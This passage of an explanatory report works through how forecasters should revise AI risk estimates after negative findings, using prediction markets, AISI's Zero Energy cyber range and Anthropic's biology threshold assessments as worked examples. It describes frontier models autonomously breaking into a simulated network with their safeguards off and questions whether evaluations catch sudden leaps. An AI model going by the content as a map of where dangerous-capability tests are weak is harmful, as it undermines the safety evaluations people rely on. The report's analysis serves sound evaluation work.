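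The forecasters underestimated revenue the most. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached about $30 billion. The record gives a reason to lower predicted benefits in trials with human participants, but little reason to lower predictions of test scores or of the industry's growth.

### Which results forecasters say would change their minds

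A forecaster can decide in advance which results would matter. METR tried this in a pilot with the same institute that ran the biorisk surveys, asking eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about the automation of AI research. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, measured by how much extra computing power would produce the same improvement with older methods. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

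If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, which multiplies the odds by 2.5. The experts' median would barely change, at 20.5%. Neither group expected to learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

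The pilot's questions were about successes, but the answers also bear on failures. Suppose a superforecaster whose risk forecast is 8% gives AI a 30% chance of succeeding at the month-long projects and would raise the forecast to 18% if it did. Failure should then lower the forecast to 3.7%. For RE-Bench, suppose the same forecaster puts the chance of success at 90% and would raise the forecast only to 8.5%. Failure should then lower it to 3.5%. Forecasters should therefore pay attention when AI fails a test that everyone expected it to pass, because the failure can be very informative even if a success would not have been.

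The experts and superforecasters still disagreed on some questions under every hypothetical result. The experts' median estimate was at least 18% for each of four extreme social outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for each. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. These medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, but they suggest that people can agree on what a test shows and still disagree about its implications.

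### Whether the biology panel overreacted

Psychologists and economists have found that whether people revise too much or too little depends on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked them to estimate which deck it had come from. People revised too much when the likelihood ratio was below 1.5, treating very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong, and too little when the ratio was well above 1.5.

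The explanation is that people can usually tell which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they assume something in between. Augenblick and colleagues express this as a formula, where strength is the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

perceived strength = *k* × (true strength)^*β*, with *β* between 0 and 1

If *β* were 0.5, for illustration, and people judged a ratio of 1.5 correctly, they would treat a null result with a ratio of 0.9 as if its ratio were 0.81, and one with a ratio of 0.1 as if its ratio were 0.38. In the second case, someone who starts at 50% would drop to 28%, when the evidence justifies 9%.

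The panel's factor of 0.67 is the reciprocal of 1.5, which puts it at the crossover, but this doesn't show that the panel responded correctly, because the crossover concerns the true strength of the evidence and 0.67 measures the panel's response. In the previous section's example, a likelihood ratio of 0.42 for the capability lowered the risk from 0.50% to 0.42%, a factor of 0.84. On a logarithmic scale, the panel's revision was more than twice as large. If 0.84 is about right, the panel's median overreacted by roughly as much as people do to weak evidence in the card experiment. But the example leaves out the news about novices without AI, which justifies some of the extra movement.

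The panel may also have overreacted because it was forecasting an event two to three years away. Augenblick and colleagues found that prices in sports betting and stock options moved too much in response to news when the outcome was far off, and too little when it was near.

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year tournament on world events. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while the less skilled tended to re-enter their first answer or make rare, large changes. Members of the team wrote in Scientific American that an hour of training, given to a random half of the participants, led to smaller, more frequent revisions and better accuracy.

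The tournament study is only loosely comparable to Parry and colleagues' study, so the 30 unchanged estimates may not indicate poor forecasting. Tournament participants chose when to return to a question, whereas Parry and colleagues asked everyone to answer again. The tournament study also measured revisions in percentage points, which makes drops from 0.3% to 0.2% and from 0.3% to 0.01% both look tiny, even though the second divides the odds by 30. Advice to revise very small probabilities in small steps therefore has to refer to proportional changes.

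Small revisions were also partly a result of skill rather than a cause of it. Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. A forecaster who starts with a bad estimate won't improve it just by keeping revisions small.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Its author had previously thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible. The odds roughly halved for the near date but fell by less than a fifth for the later one. A reader asked whether the revision was too large a response to one model. In 2026, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* reported that a forecast for the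 same event by the end of 2028 had risen from 15% to about 30%. The later rise doesn't prove that the cut was unreasonable when it was made, but it does show the risk of revising a forecast heavily on a single year's evidence.

### Whether any panel used a base rate

No panel is known to have started from a base rate for how often findings are overturned, unsurprisingly, since nobody has measured one. The biology panel's forecasts for future trials show what it assumed instead. Its median forecast for the AI group was a 7% success rate if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the 2030 forecasts fell between 8% and 15%.

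If the internet group stayed near 6.6%, a repeat study of the same size would probably miss an increase to 11%. Hong and colleagues calculated only about a 36% chance of detecting even a rise to 12%. The median panelist's forecast therefore implied that a repeat after five more years of AI development would most likely find "no significant difference" again.

Even with the longest half-life considered earlier, 24 months, there is about an 80% chance that newer systems would overtake a typical negative finding by mid-2030. Laboratory skill may well be an exception, because a better model doesn't improve its user's manual skill. But the earlier panel expected that AI wouldn't pass the virology test until after 2030, and it passed in April 2025.

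## How prediction markets moved after studies

The biology panel gave its estimates three months apart, so other news could have affected the second set. Traders can respond to a study within minutes, so a market should make the study's effect easier to isolate. But there appears to be no record of a clean market reaction to Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, METR's slowdown study or the biology trial. The best-documented market reaction to failed tests comes from physics.

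### Turning two prices into a likelihood ratio

A market's reaction to a study can be measured as the odds implied by a price soon after publication, divided by the odds implied by the last price before it. If the contract pays out when the capability exists, this is roughly the likelihood ratio that traders gave the study. For example, a fall from 20% to 16% takes the odds from 0.25 to 0.19, a factor of 0.76.

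Other news may have caused part of that fall. Suppose a similar contract unaffected by the study fell by a factor of 0.9 the same day because a company delayed a model. Dividing 0.76 by 0.9 leaves about 0.85 for the study. A shorter window lets in less unrelated news but may close before most traders have read the paper. The window also has to open before the result leaks, which is hard to guarantee when a trial ends six months before publication, as the biology trial did.

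Prices can fall a long way without any study. After hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, traders on Polymarket, a real-money exchange, put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. By the start of June the price was 5%, so the odds had fallen to 0.22 times their earlier value. According to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, the price fell as the shock of the first reports faded. An infectious-disease researcher told the magazine that the chance of a global outbreak was "very, very low", so much of the fall may have been traders correcting a price that started too high.

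### The LK-99 markets

In July 2023, a Korean team claimed that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure, meaning that it conducted electricity without resistance. No known material does this under those conditions. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the result within weeks. About 6,600 people bet play money on the outcome in *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023), a market on the website Manifold.

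On 2 August, Roots of Progress' *Jason’s links digest, 2023-08-02* (2023) put Manifold's price at about one in three. A week later, Roots of Progress reported that the markets on Manifold and Kalshi, a real-money exchange, had "tanked". Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Links For August 2023* (2023) reported that prices on Manifold and Polymarket fell from "high-30s%" to about 10% within a week. A fall from 38% to 10% multiplies the odds of success by 0.18, the same change as from evidence between five and six times as likely under failure as under success.

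That factor covers everything traders learned that week. Several laboratories had failed to find superconductivity, and others had shown that a copper sulfide impurity could produce the same sudden drop in resistance. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) later confirmed the impurity explanation.

The effect of the first failed replication is even harder to isolate. On 31 July, Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023) reported in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* that their sample showed no sign of bulk superconductivity at room temperature. The same day, a physicist in California posted a calculation that some people took as support for the Korean claim. The forum post *My current LK99 questions* describes a large jump in the market right after the calculation. Someone comparing prices before and after that day could have concluded that the failed replication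 had made traders more confident.

Traders also had a good reason not to react much to one failure. *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) stresses that the ingredients had to be very pure, so a laboratory could fail because it made the material badly. If each attempt had a 20% chance of detecting real superconductivity, one failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and it would take seven or eight independent failures to bring the combined ratio down to 0.18. The impurity finding was probably stronger evidence than any single failure, because it explained the original measurements without superconductivity.

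The starting price may have been too high as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) argues that the markets followed media hype rather than expert opinion. On Manifold, the biggest bettors against LK-99 included a superforecaster and several of the site's most successful traders, while the biggest bettors in favor had no comparable record. Prices on the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi also reached the 40s or 50s. One failure doesn't show that a price of 40% was wrong. The difference between the two groups' records is better evidence, although the blog's author had bet against LK-99 and wrote after winning.

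If the author is right, the change in price overstates the strength of the evidence. Suppose well-informed traders would have moved from 15% to 7%, which multiplies the odds by 0.43. A market that fell from 40% to 7% multiplied them by 0.11, but most of that drop came from correcting the initial mistake.

A forecaster also has to compare prices for the same contract. On 31 July, the two largest markets were within one percentage point of each other, but the Metaculus forecast was much lower. Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* attributes the gap to wording, because the markets asked whether any replication would succeed and Metaculus asked only about the first. Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) shows a community forecast of 10%. Switching from Manifold's one in three to Metaculus' 10% would look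 like a strong reaction even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Why distant, thinly traded contracts react poorly

In September 2024, more than a year after physicists dismissed LK-99, Manifold still showed a 3% chance of replication before 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus, who don't have to tie up money to make a prediction, ended at 0.1% on a stricter question, *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023), which resolved "No".

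Traders seldom gain enough from correcting a small error in a distant contract to justify tying up their money. Suppose a trader is certain that an event won't happen and can buy a contract that pays $1 in two years if it doesn't. If savings earn 4% a year, the trader should pay at most 92.5 cents. Unless the exchange pays interest, the price of the event can therefore stay at 7.5% with nobody willing to push it lower. A study that ought to cut the probability from 5% to 1% might not move the price. In a forecasting tournament that Astral Codex Ten describes, the top performers concentrated on markets that would resolve quickly so that they could reinvest their winnings.

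Changes in small risks are even harder to track. An exchange that quotes prices in whole cents can't show a fall from 0.3% to 0.2%, which was the change in the biology panel's median.

When a market has few traders, its price may just reflect the last bet, which someone could have placed weeks before the study. One new bet can then move the price sharply, whether or not the bettor has read the study. Even the LK-99 contract on Polymarket had attracted only a little over $1 million when Saleem, in *The Quest For Ideal Superconductor*, judged it easy to manipulate.

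Heavy trading doesn't guarantee the right reaction either. Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction to news about distant outcomes in markets that included heavily traded options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

### The market on METR's second experiment

The closest thing to a market on a negative AI finding is Manifold's *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers* (2025). Users could bet on what METR's second experiment would find, with ranges from a speedup of more than 5% to a slowdown of more than 20%.

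| Copy of the market page | Traders | Speedup of more than 5% | Any slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-November 2025 | 4 | 38% | 46% |
| Stored in December 2025 | 9 | 39% | 49% |
| Stored in April 2026 | 13 | 35% | 52% |

The last copy may show a price from before METR published its results on 24 February 2026, so the fall from 39% to 35% can't be treated as a reaction to them. The fall is also in the wrong direction, since METR estimated an 18% speedup for programmers from the original trial. By then, users had traded about 1,300 mana, Manifold's play money, and every new user gets 1,000 for free.

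The contract's rules would have made it hard to use even with more traders. It would pay out on the estimate for programmers similar to the original group, but only if METR was comfortable comparing the two groups. If METR reported only on the full new group, or published nothing before August 2026, the market would resolve "N/A", which on Manifold cancels the bets. METR did publish a separate estimate, but also called its data unreliable. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to people presenting the 18% as a finding. So a trader could have predicted the number correctly and still had good reason to expect the bets to be cancelled.

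The other forecasts are no more useful. The Metaculus question *How much will using AI add to (or subtract from) the time* (2025) had one forecaster shortly after it opened. A broader market on Manifold asked whether a randomized trial would find, before 2027, that AI makes experienced open-source developers more productive. It stood at 61% around November 2025, four months after METR reported a slowdown, but a single price can't show how far that result moved the market.

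### Replication markets

Social scientists have run better markets on research, but they used them to predict whether findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber and colleagues let researchers bet on psychology findings, and the final prices predicted the right outcome for 71% of 41 studies. Camerer and colleagues (2018) did the same for 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The average price implied that 63% would replicate, and 62% did.

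Participants in these markets traded before they knew the results, so the prices measure how well people predict a study's result, not how they respond to it. Someone forecasting AI risk could still use such a market before a repeat of the biology trial to estimate the chance of a positive result, and then check that the planned upward and downward revisions cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

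### The August 2025 fall in technology shares

Share prices are a possible substitute for prediction markets because so many people trade shares, but other news can move them at the same time as a study. On 19 August 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 3.5% and those in the software company Palantir by about 9%. Many commentators blamed *The GenAI Divide*, a report from an MIT project, which claimed that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and investors were also waiting for a speech on interest rates by the head of the US central bank.

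The MIT report was about adoption, even if it caused the whole fall. A company may get no return from a very capable model if its staff don't use it or use it for the wrong job. Better AI can also lower a particular company's share price. In January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train, because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

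A fall in a share's price isn't enough to tell whether investors have changed their forecast or only become more nervous. Suppose a share is worth $150 if businesses adopt AI quickly and $50 if they don't, and investors think the two equally likely, so it trades at $100. A fall of 3.5% could mean that they now put the probability of quick adoption at 46.5%, which multiplies the odds by 0.87. But the same fall could happen without any change in their forecast. If they value the share by its yearly payout and used to accept a 4% return, the price would fall by 3.5% if nervousness led them to demand 4.15%.

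### Augenblick and Rabin's test for overreaction

Where a market has a long record of prices, there is a way to look for overreaction without knowing how strong each piece of news was. Augenblick and Rabin compare two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For rational beliefs:

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

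For a single change from *p* to *q*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). By conservation of expected evidence, *q* must equal *p* on average, so this difference averages to zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with someone estimating the chance that two coin tosses both land heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, as the rule requires.

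The approximate LK-99 prices give this series:

| Change in price | Squared change |
|---|---|
| 33% to 10% (August 2023) | 0.053 |
| 10% to 3% (by September 2024) | 0.005 |
| 3% to 0% (resolution in January 2025) | 0.001 |
| Total movement | 0.059 |
| Reduction in uncertainty, 0.33 × 0.67 | 0.221 |

Movement was only about a quarter of the reduction in uncertainty, but that doesn't by itself show that traders underreacted, because the two are equal only on average over all the ways events could have gone. If LK-99 had turned out to work after the price reached 10%, the jump to 100% would have brought total movement to at least 0.86. Series that end at the outcome people thought more likely usually show less movement than average, as the coin series does when the first toss is tails.

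The total also depends on which prices it includes. If the price had risen from 33% to 60% and fallen back before dropping to 10%, the movement would have been 0.20, close to the full reduction in uncertainty. Counting every trade, however, can overstate movement. If a contract near 20% alternates between 20% and 24% because buyers and sellers quote slightly different prices, a hundred such changes add 0.16 of movement, as much as the contract's entire initial uncertainty.

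One series can prove overreaction only if it is extremely volatile. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when a rational person's beliefs start at 50% and end in certainty, their movement exceeds about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. They think the true threshold is nearer 1.31, but reaching even that would take about 15 swings of 30 percentage points each. A single series can't prove underreaction, however little it moves, because some rational beliefs approach the truth in many tiny steps.

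The test works better on many series together. Augenblick and Rabin found that people's forecasts of world events moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. On Betfair, a large sports betting exchange, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. As a rule of thumb, they recommend their main test only for data with a total movement of at least 3. Contracts that start at 20% have an expected movement of 0.16 each by the time they resolve, so about 19 contracts would be enough. Contracts that start at 0.3%, like the biology panel's outbreak estimate, would require about a thousand.

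## The full procedure applied to two findings

Neither the panels nor the markets offer a model response to copy, so a forecaster has to work out each revision step by step:

1. Name the harm, the date and the capability that connects them, precisely enough that somebody else could later say whether each one occurred.
2. Write down a prior for the capability and the reference class it came from, along with the risk of harm with the capability and without it.
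3. State what each possible result would do to the prior, and check that the resulting estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior.
4. Estimate the test's sensitivity, including the chance that the testers got the system's best performance.
5. Calculate the likelihood ratio, from the counts if the study gives them, and apply it to the prior odds.
6. Add the chance that a newer model acquires the capability by the date.
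7. Average the risks with and without the capability, weighted by the new probability.
8. Set a date to look again.

The forecaster should do the first three steps before reading the result, because it is easy to pick a prior that suits a known result. People often learn the result from a headline first, but they can still do the third step by starting with the result that didn't occur. For example, someone who has read that a model failed can ask what they would have concluded from a success, and how likely a success had seemed. These answers are less trustworthy than ones written down in advance, since a failure tends to look obvious afterwards.

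### Counting the same evidence twice

The easiest way to overreact is to update the forecast separately for each report of the same study. AISI described its Zero Energy tests in a blog post and a technical report, and The Guardian, The Next Web and Thesis9 also covered them. All five accounts describe the same runs. A null result with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 33%. Applying the ratio once for each account would lower it to 3%.

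Later accounts can still supply useful details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the dates when AISI tested the newer model. A forecaster should use such details to correct the estimated sensitivity, then apply one ratio for the whole study.

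A forecaster's prior may also reflect a result before it is published. Suppose a forecaster puts a capability at 50% and the test would detect it half the time, with no false positives. A null result then has a 75% chance and would lower the estimate to 33%. If a leak makes the forecaster 95% sure that the model failed, the estimate should already drop to 0.95 × 33.3% + 0.05 × 100%, or 36.7%. Publication then lowers it by only three more points. Someone who starts from 36.7% and applies the full likelihood ratio of 0.5 ends at 22%, which is too low.

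Someone who expected the failure only because the task seemed hard hasn't used the result yet, and should still apply the full ratio.

Two studies can also overlap by using the same test method. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the method can bring out a certain capability at all. If it can, each study that uses it has an 80% chance of detecting the capability. One null result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.44. The table shows how far further null results move a forecaster who starts at 50%.

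| Null results | Ratio if independent | Probability | Ratio with a shared method | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 31% | 0.44 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 16% | 0.33 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 2% | 0.30 | 23% |

The second null from the shared method has a ratio of about 0.75 by itself, because the first null already raised the chance that the method doesn't work. A null from a new, equally good method would again have a ratio of 0.44.

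Tests of the same model provide overlapping evidence even when their methods differ. Suppose we want to know whether any leading model has a capability, and if one does, there is a 60% chance that the tested model has it. A negative result from a perfect test of that model has a ratio of 0.4. A second perfect test of the same model adds nothing, but a negative result from a perfect test of another company's model could bring the ratio down to 0.16 if the two results are independent.

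### GPT-5.6 Sol on the Zero Energy range

The failure of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy is a convenient example because newer models have since solved the range. The example is a reconstruction, though, because the public never had to make a forecast from the failure alone. The AI Security Institute published Sol's failure on 1 December 2026 in the same report as the newer models' successes.

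Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute deliberately left a weak route into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. Constantin reports that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models worked without internet access and with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network had automated security controls but no human defenders.

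A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though it gave them no login credentials. That makes Sol's failure slightly stronger evidence than a failure from outside the network would have been. But the institute acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The time limit could easily have mattered, since the more capable GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to solve the range.

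For the prior, a forecaster could have started with Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes it as the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, it solved The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts, but did not solve Cooling Tower. Sol seemed only a little better. The security company Irregular found that Sol could discover previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success.

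A prior of 20% that Sol could solve a harder range therefore seems reasonable. A natural definition of "could solve" is succeeding three times in ten, because the first model to solve each of the two earlier ranges succeeded that often.

Suppose Sol had ten attempts, as models did on the earlier ranges. A model with a 30% success rate would fail all ten 2.8% of the time. If there was a 70% chance that the time limit, tokens and prompts were adequate, the likelihood ratio is:

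0.7 × 0.028 + 0.3 ≈ 0.32

This lowers the probability that Sol could solve the range with a good setup from 20% to 7.4%. The third step is to check that the estimates after a success and after a failure, weighted by their chances, average to the original 20%. A model can hardly break into a hardened network by accident, so a success would have raised the estimate to 100%. The forecaster should have given a success a 13.6% chance beforehand, and 13.6% × 100% + 86.4% × 7.4% is 20%.

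The number of attempts matters little beyond ten. Twelve attempts would also have given an estimate of 7%, while three would have given 12%.

### Forecasting the successors

The sixth step needs a starting date. The tested model's release is a safer choice than the test date, because newer models may already exist by the time of the test. OpenAI released Sol in July 2026, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about four months later.

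With a half-life of 12 months, there is a 21% chance that a newer model overtakes a sound negative finding within four months. There is also a 7.4% chance that Sol could solve the range despite failing, in which case a better model almost certainly could too. The probability that a newer model would solve Zero Energy by mid-November is therefore 7.4% + 92.6% × 21%, or about 27%. Without Sol's failure, the estimate would have been 37%.

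To estimate the effect on the risk of harm, suppose that the yearly risk of some serious cyberattack is 1% if no AI can break into such a network and 2% if one can. These figures are invented, but the gap between them should be narrow because a test on a range without active defenders can't show whether a model would escape detection. Sol's failure lowers the estimated risk from 1.37% to 1.27%, a relative drop of about 7%.

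A forecaster also had evidence about the next model. In August, OpenAI had rated Sol "High" for cyber capability but wrote that it could not rule out "Critical", the top rating, for its upcoming model Astra. One way for a model to reach that rating is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal, which is close to what Zero Energy tests. If OpenAI was four times as likely to issue such a warning about a model that could solve the range as about one that couldn't, the warning raises the forecast from 27% to 59%.

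Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump, with GPT-6 Astra solving 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges and Sol solving 34. Suppose this finding alone would also deserve a ratio of about three. Multiplying it in would raise the probability from 59% to 81%, but most of that increase would be double counting, because Irregular was working with OpenAI and both findings probably reflect the same improvement in the same model.

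### Scoring the forecast

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished. Applying the zero-success calculation to their zero failures gives 95% lower bounds of 78% and 76%, respectively, on their success rates under those conditions.

The Brier score is a common way to grade a forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

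| How the forecaster responded to Sol's failure | Probability that a newer model succeeds | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Took it to mean that AI would not do this in 2026 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Half-life of 24 months | 18% | 0.68 |
| Half-life of 12 months | 27% | 0.54 |
| Half-life of 6 months | 42% | 0.34 |
| Half-life of 12 months and OpenAI's warning | 59% | 0.17 |
| The same, with Irregular's result as independent evidence | 81% | 0.04 |

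The forecast of 7% for Sol itself can't be scored, because nobody has published a further attempt with better settings.

The forecaster who double counted got the best score in the table, which shows how little one outcome can reveal about a method. If the evidence justified 59%, forecasting 81% in many such cases would give an average score of 0.29, worse than the 0.24 from forecasting 59%.

The case also favors high forecasts because it was chosen with hindsight. A forecaster who always says 99% gets a nearly perfect score on findings picked because they were overturned. A fair test would include every model that has failed on one of the institute's ranges and measure how long each failure lasted.

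The earlier ranges give some reason to think a 12-month half-life was too long for this kind of test. By the time Sol came out, models had solved both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had scored 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones, up from the original's 3. A forecaster who used cyber ranges as the reference class, instead of negative findings in general, would have expected models to solve Zero Energy sooner. But two ranges are very few, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that even the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. According to Thesis9, the institute has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts of cyber capability this year.

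### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

The second finding is still open. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a model at the lower threshold, CB-1, as able to give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, like its predecessors, had not reached CB-2.

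This judgement rests partly on an exercise in which people used the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results from the system card. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

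Other results from the exercise point toward greater capability. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. People can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's programmers did, but a forecaster who reads only the verdict "not crossed" misses the direction these figures moved.

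Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict and thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement took the model over the threshold. This agreement should not count as a second null result, because it is based on the same evidence. Mowshowitz also complains that nobody knows what score would have triggered the threshold, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", meaning the day a model makes a sudden leap.

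Without a published trigger, outsiders can't complete the third step and can only guess at the fourth. Sensitivity here is the chance that Anthropic would have declared the threshold crossed if a model had crossed it. Outsiders can't estimate this from the method's record, because Anthropic has not yet judged any of its models to have reached CB-2. A rule such as "two reports with a feasibility score above 6" would help, even if the numbers were somewhat arbitrary.

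### Cautious and generous updates

Earlier system cards help set the prior. Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and held its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Suppose that, based on these cards, a forecaster puts the chance that Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold at 15% before seeing its assessment. That 15% already reflects the earlier negative findings, so multiplying by their likelihood ratios would count them twice.

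A generous reader could put the sensitivity at 90%, because a model that could replace rare experts should have helped at least one team produce a feasible plan, and a top score of 3 out of 10 leaves a wide margin. A cautious reader could put it at 30%, because Anthropic is judging its own product and the participants had only 16 hours. Teams reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the tools around the model, and a determined group could spend months fixing such problems.

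The harm in this example is a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people in the year from July 2027. The assumed risk is 0.3% if no model has reached CB-2 by then and 0.6% if one has. The 0.3% is close to the survey medians, but the doubling is invented, and the increase should be smaller if the safeguards on such models work well. A half-life of 12 months gives a 37% chance that a newer model crosses the threshold in the eight months before July. The table also assumes a 5% chance that Anthropic would declare the threshold crossed when it had not been.

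| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Mythos 5.2 has crossed | Some model crosses by July 2027 | Risk | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assessment | – | 15% | 46% | 0.439% | – |
| 30% (cautious) | 0.74 | 12% | 44% | 0.433% | 1.5% |
| 60% (middle) | 0.42 | 7% | 41% | 0.424% | 3.5% |
| 90% (generous) | 0.11 | 2% | 38% | 0.414% | 5.7% |

The generous reader divides the odds that this model has crossed the threshold by more than nine, but lowers the risk estimate by only about 6%. Both readers' estimates round to 0.4%.

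Mowshowitz's doubt about sudden leaps matters more than this disagreement over sensitivity. If models approach the threshold gradually, a top feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is also evidence that they won't reach it soon. A forecaster who believes this might lower the chance of a newer model crossing by July from 37% to 25%. The cut in risk in the middle row would then be 11% instead of 3.5%. If progress comes in leaps, the low score is weak evidence about the next model, and the estimate should stay near 37%.

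Performance on Zero Energy jumped sharply from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But progress in biology may be more gradual, because hacking gives a model immediate feedback on whether each attempt worked and designing a new biological agent does not.

The last step is to decide when to look again. One reasonable choice is the point at which newer models have probably undone the revision, so that the chance that some model has crossed is back at the original 15%. If *H* is the half-life, that takes:

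months = *H* × log₂[(1 − posterior) / (1 − prior)]

With a half-life of 12 months, this is about three weeks for the cautious forecaster, seven for the middle one and 11 for the generous one. The middle forecaster should therefore look again by the end of December 2026, or sooner if a company releases a stronger model.

### Which inputs matter most

The final table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest at the values used above. For Zero Energy, it shows the probability that a newer model would solve the range by mid-November, which was 59% with OpenAI's warning included. For Mythos 5.2, it shows the risk of the epidemic, which was 0.42% in the middle row. When the risk without CB-2 changes, the risk with CB-2 stays twice as high. Changing the risk without CB-2 affects the forecast's size most but doesn't affect the proportional cut, which depends on the prior, the sensitivity and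 the ratio between the two risks.

| Finding | Input | Values tried | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Likelihood ratio for news about the next model | 1 to 12 | 27% to 81% |
| Zero Energy | Half-life | 24 to 6 months | 46% to 74% |
| Zero Energy | Prior that Sol could solve it | 10% to 40% | 55% to 68% |
| Zero Energy | Chance that the setup was adequate | 90% to 50% | 54% to 63% |
| Zero Energy | Number of attempts by Sol | 12 to 3 | 59% to 63% |
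| Mythos 5.2 | Risk without CB-2 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.14% to 1.4% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Risk with CB-2 | 0.4% to 1.2% | 0.34% to 0.67% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Half-life | 24 to 6 months | 0.38% to 0.49% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Prior that it has crossed | 5% to 30% | 0.42% to 0.44% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Sensitivity of the assessment | 90% to 30% | 0.41% to 0.43% |
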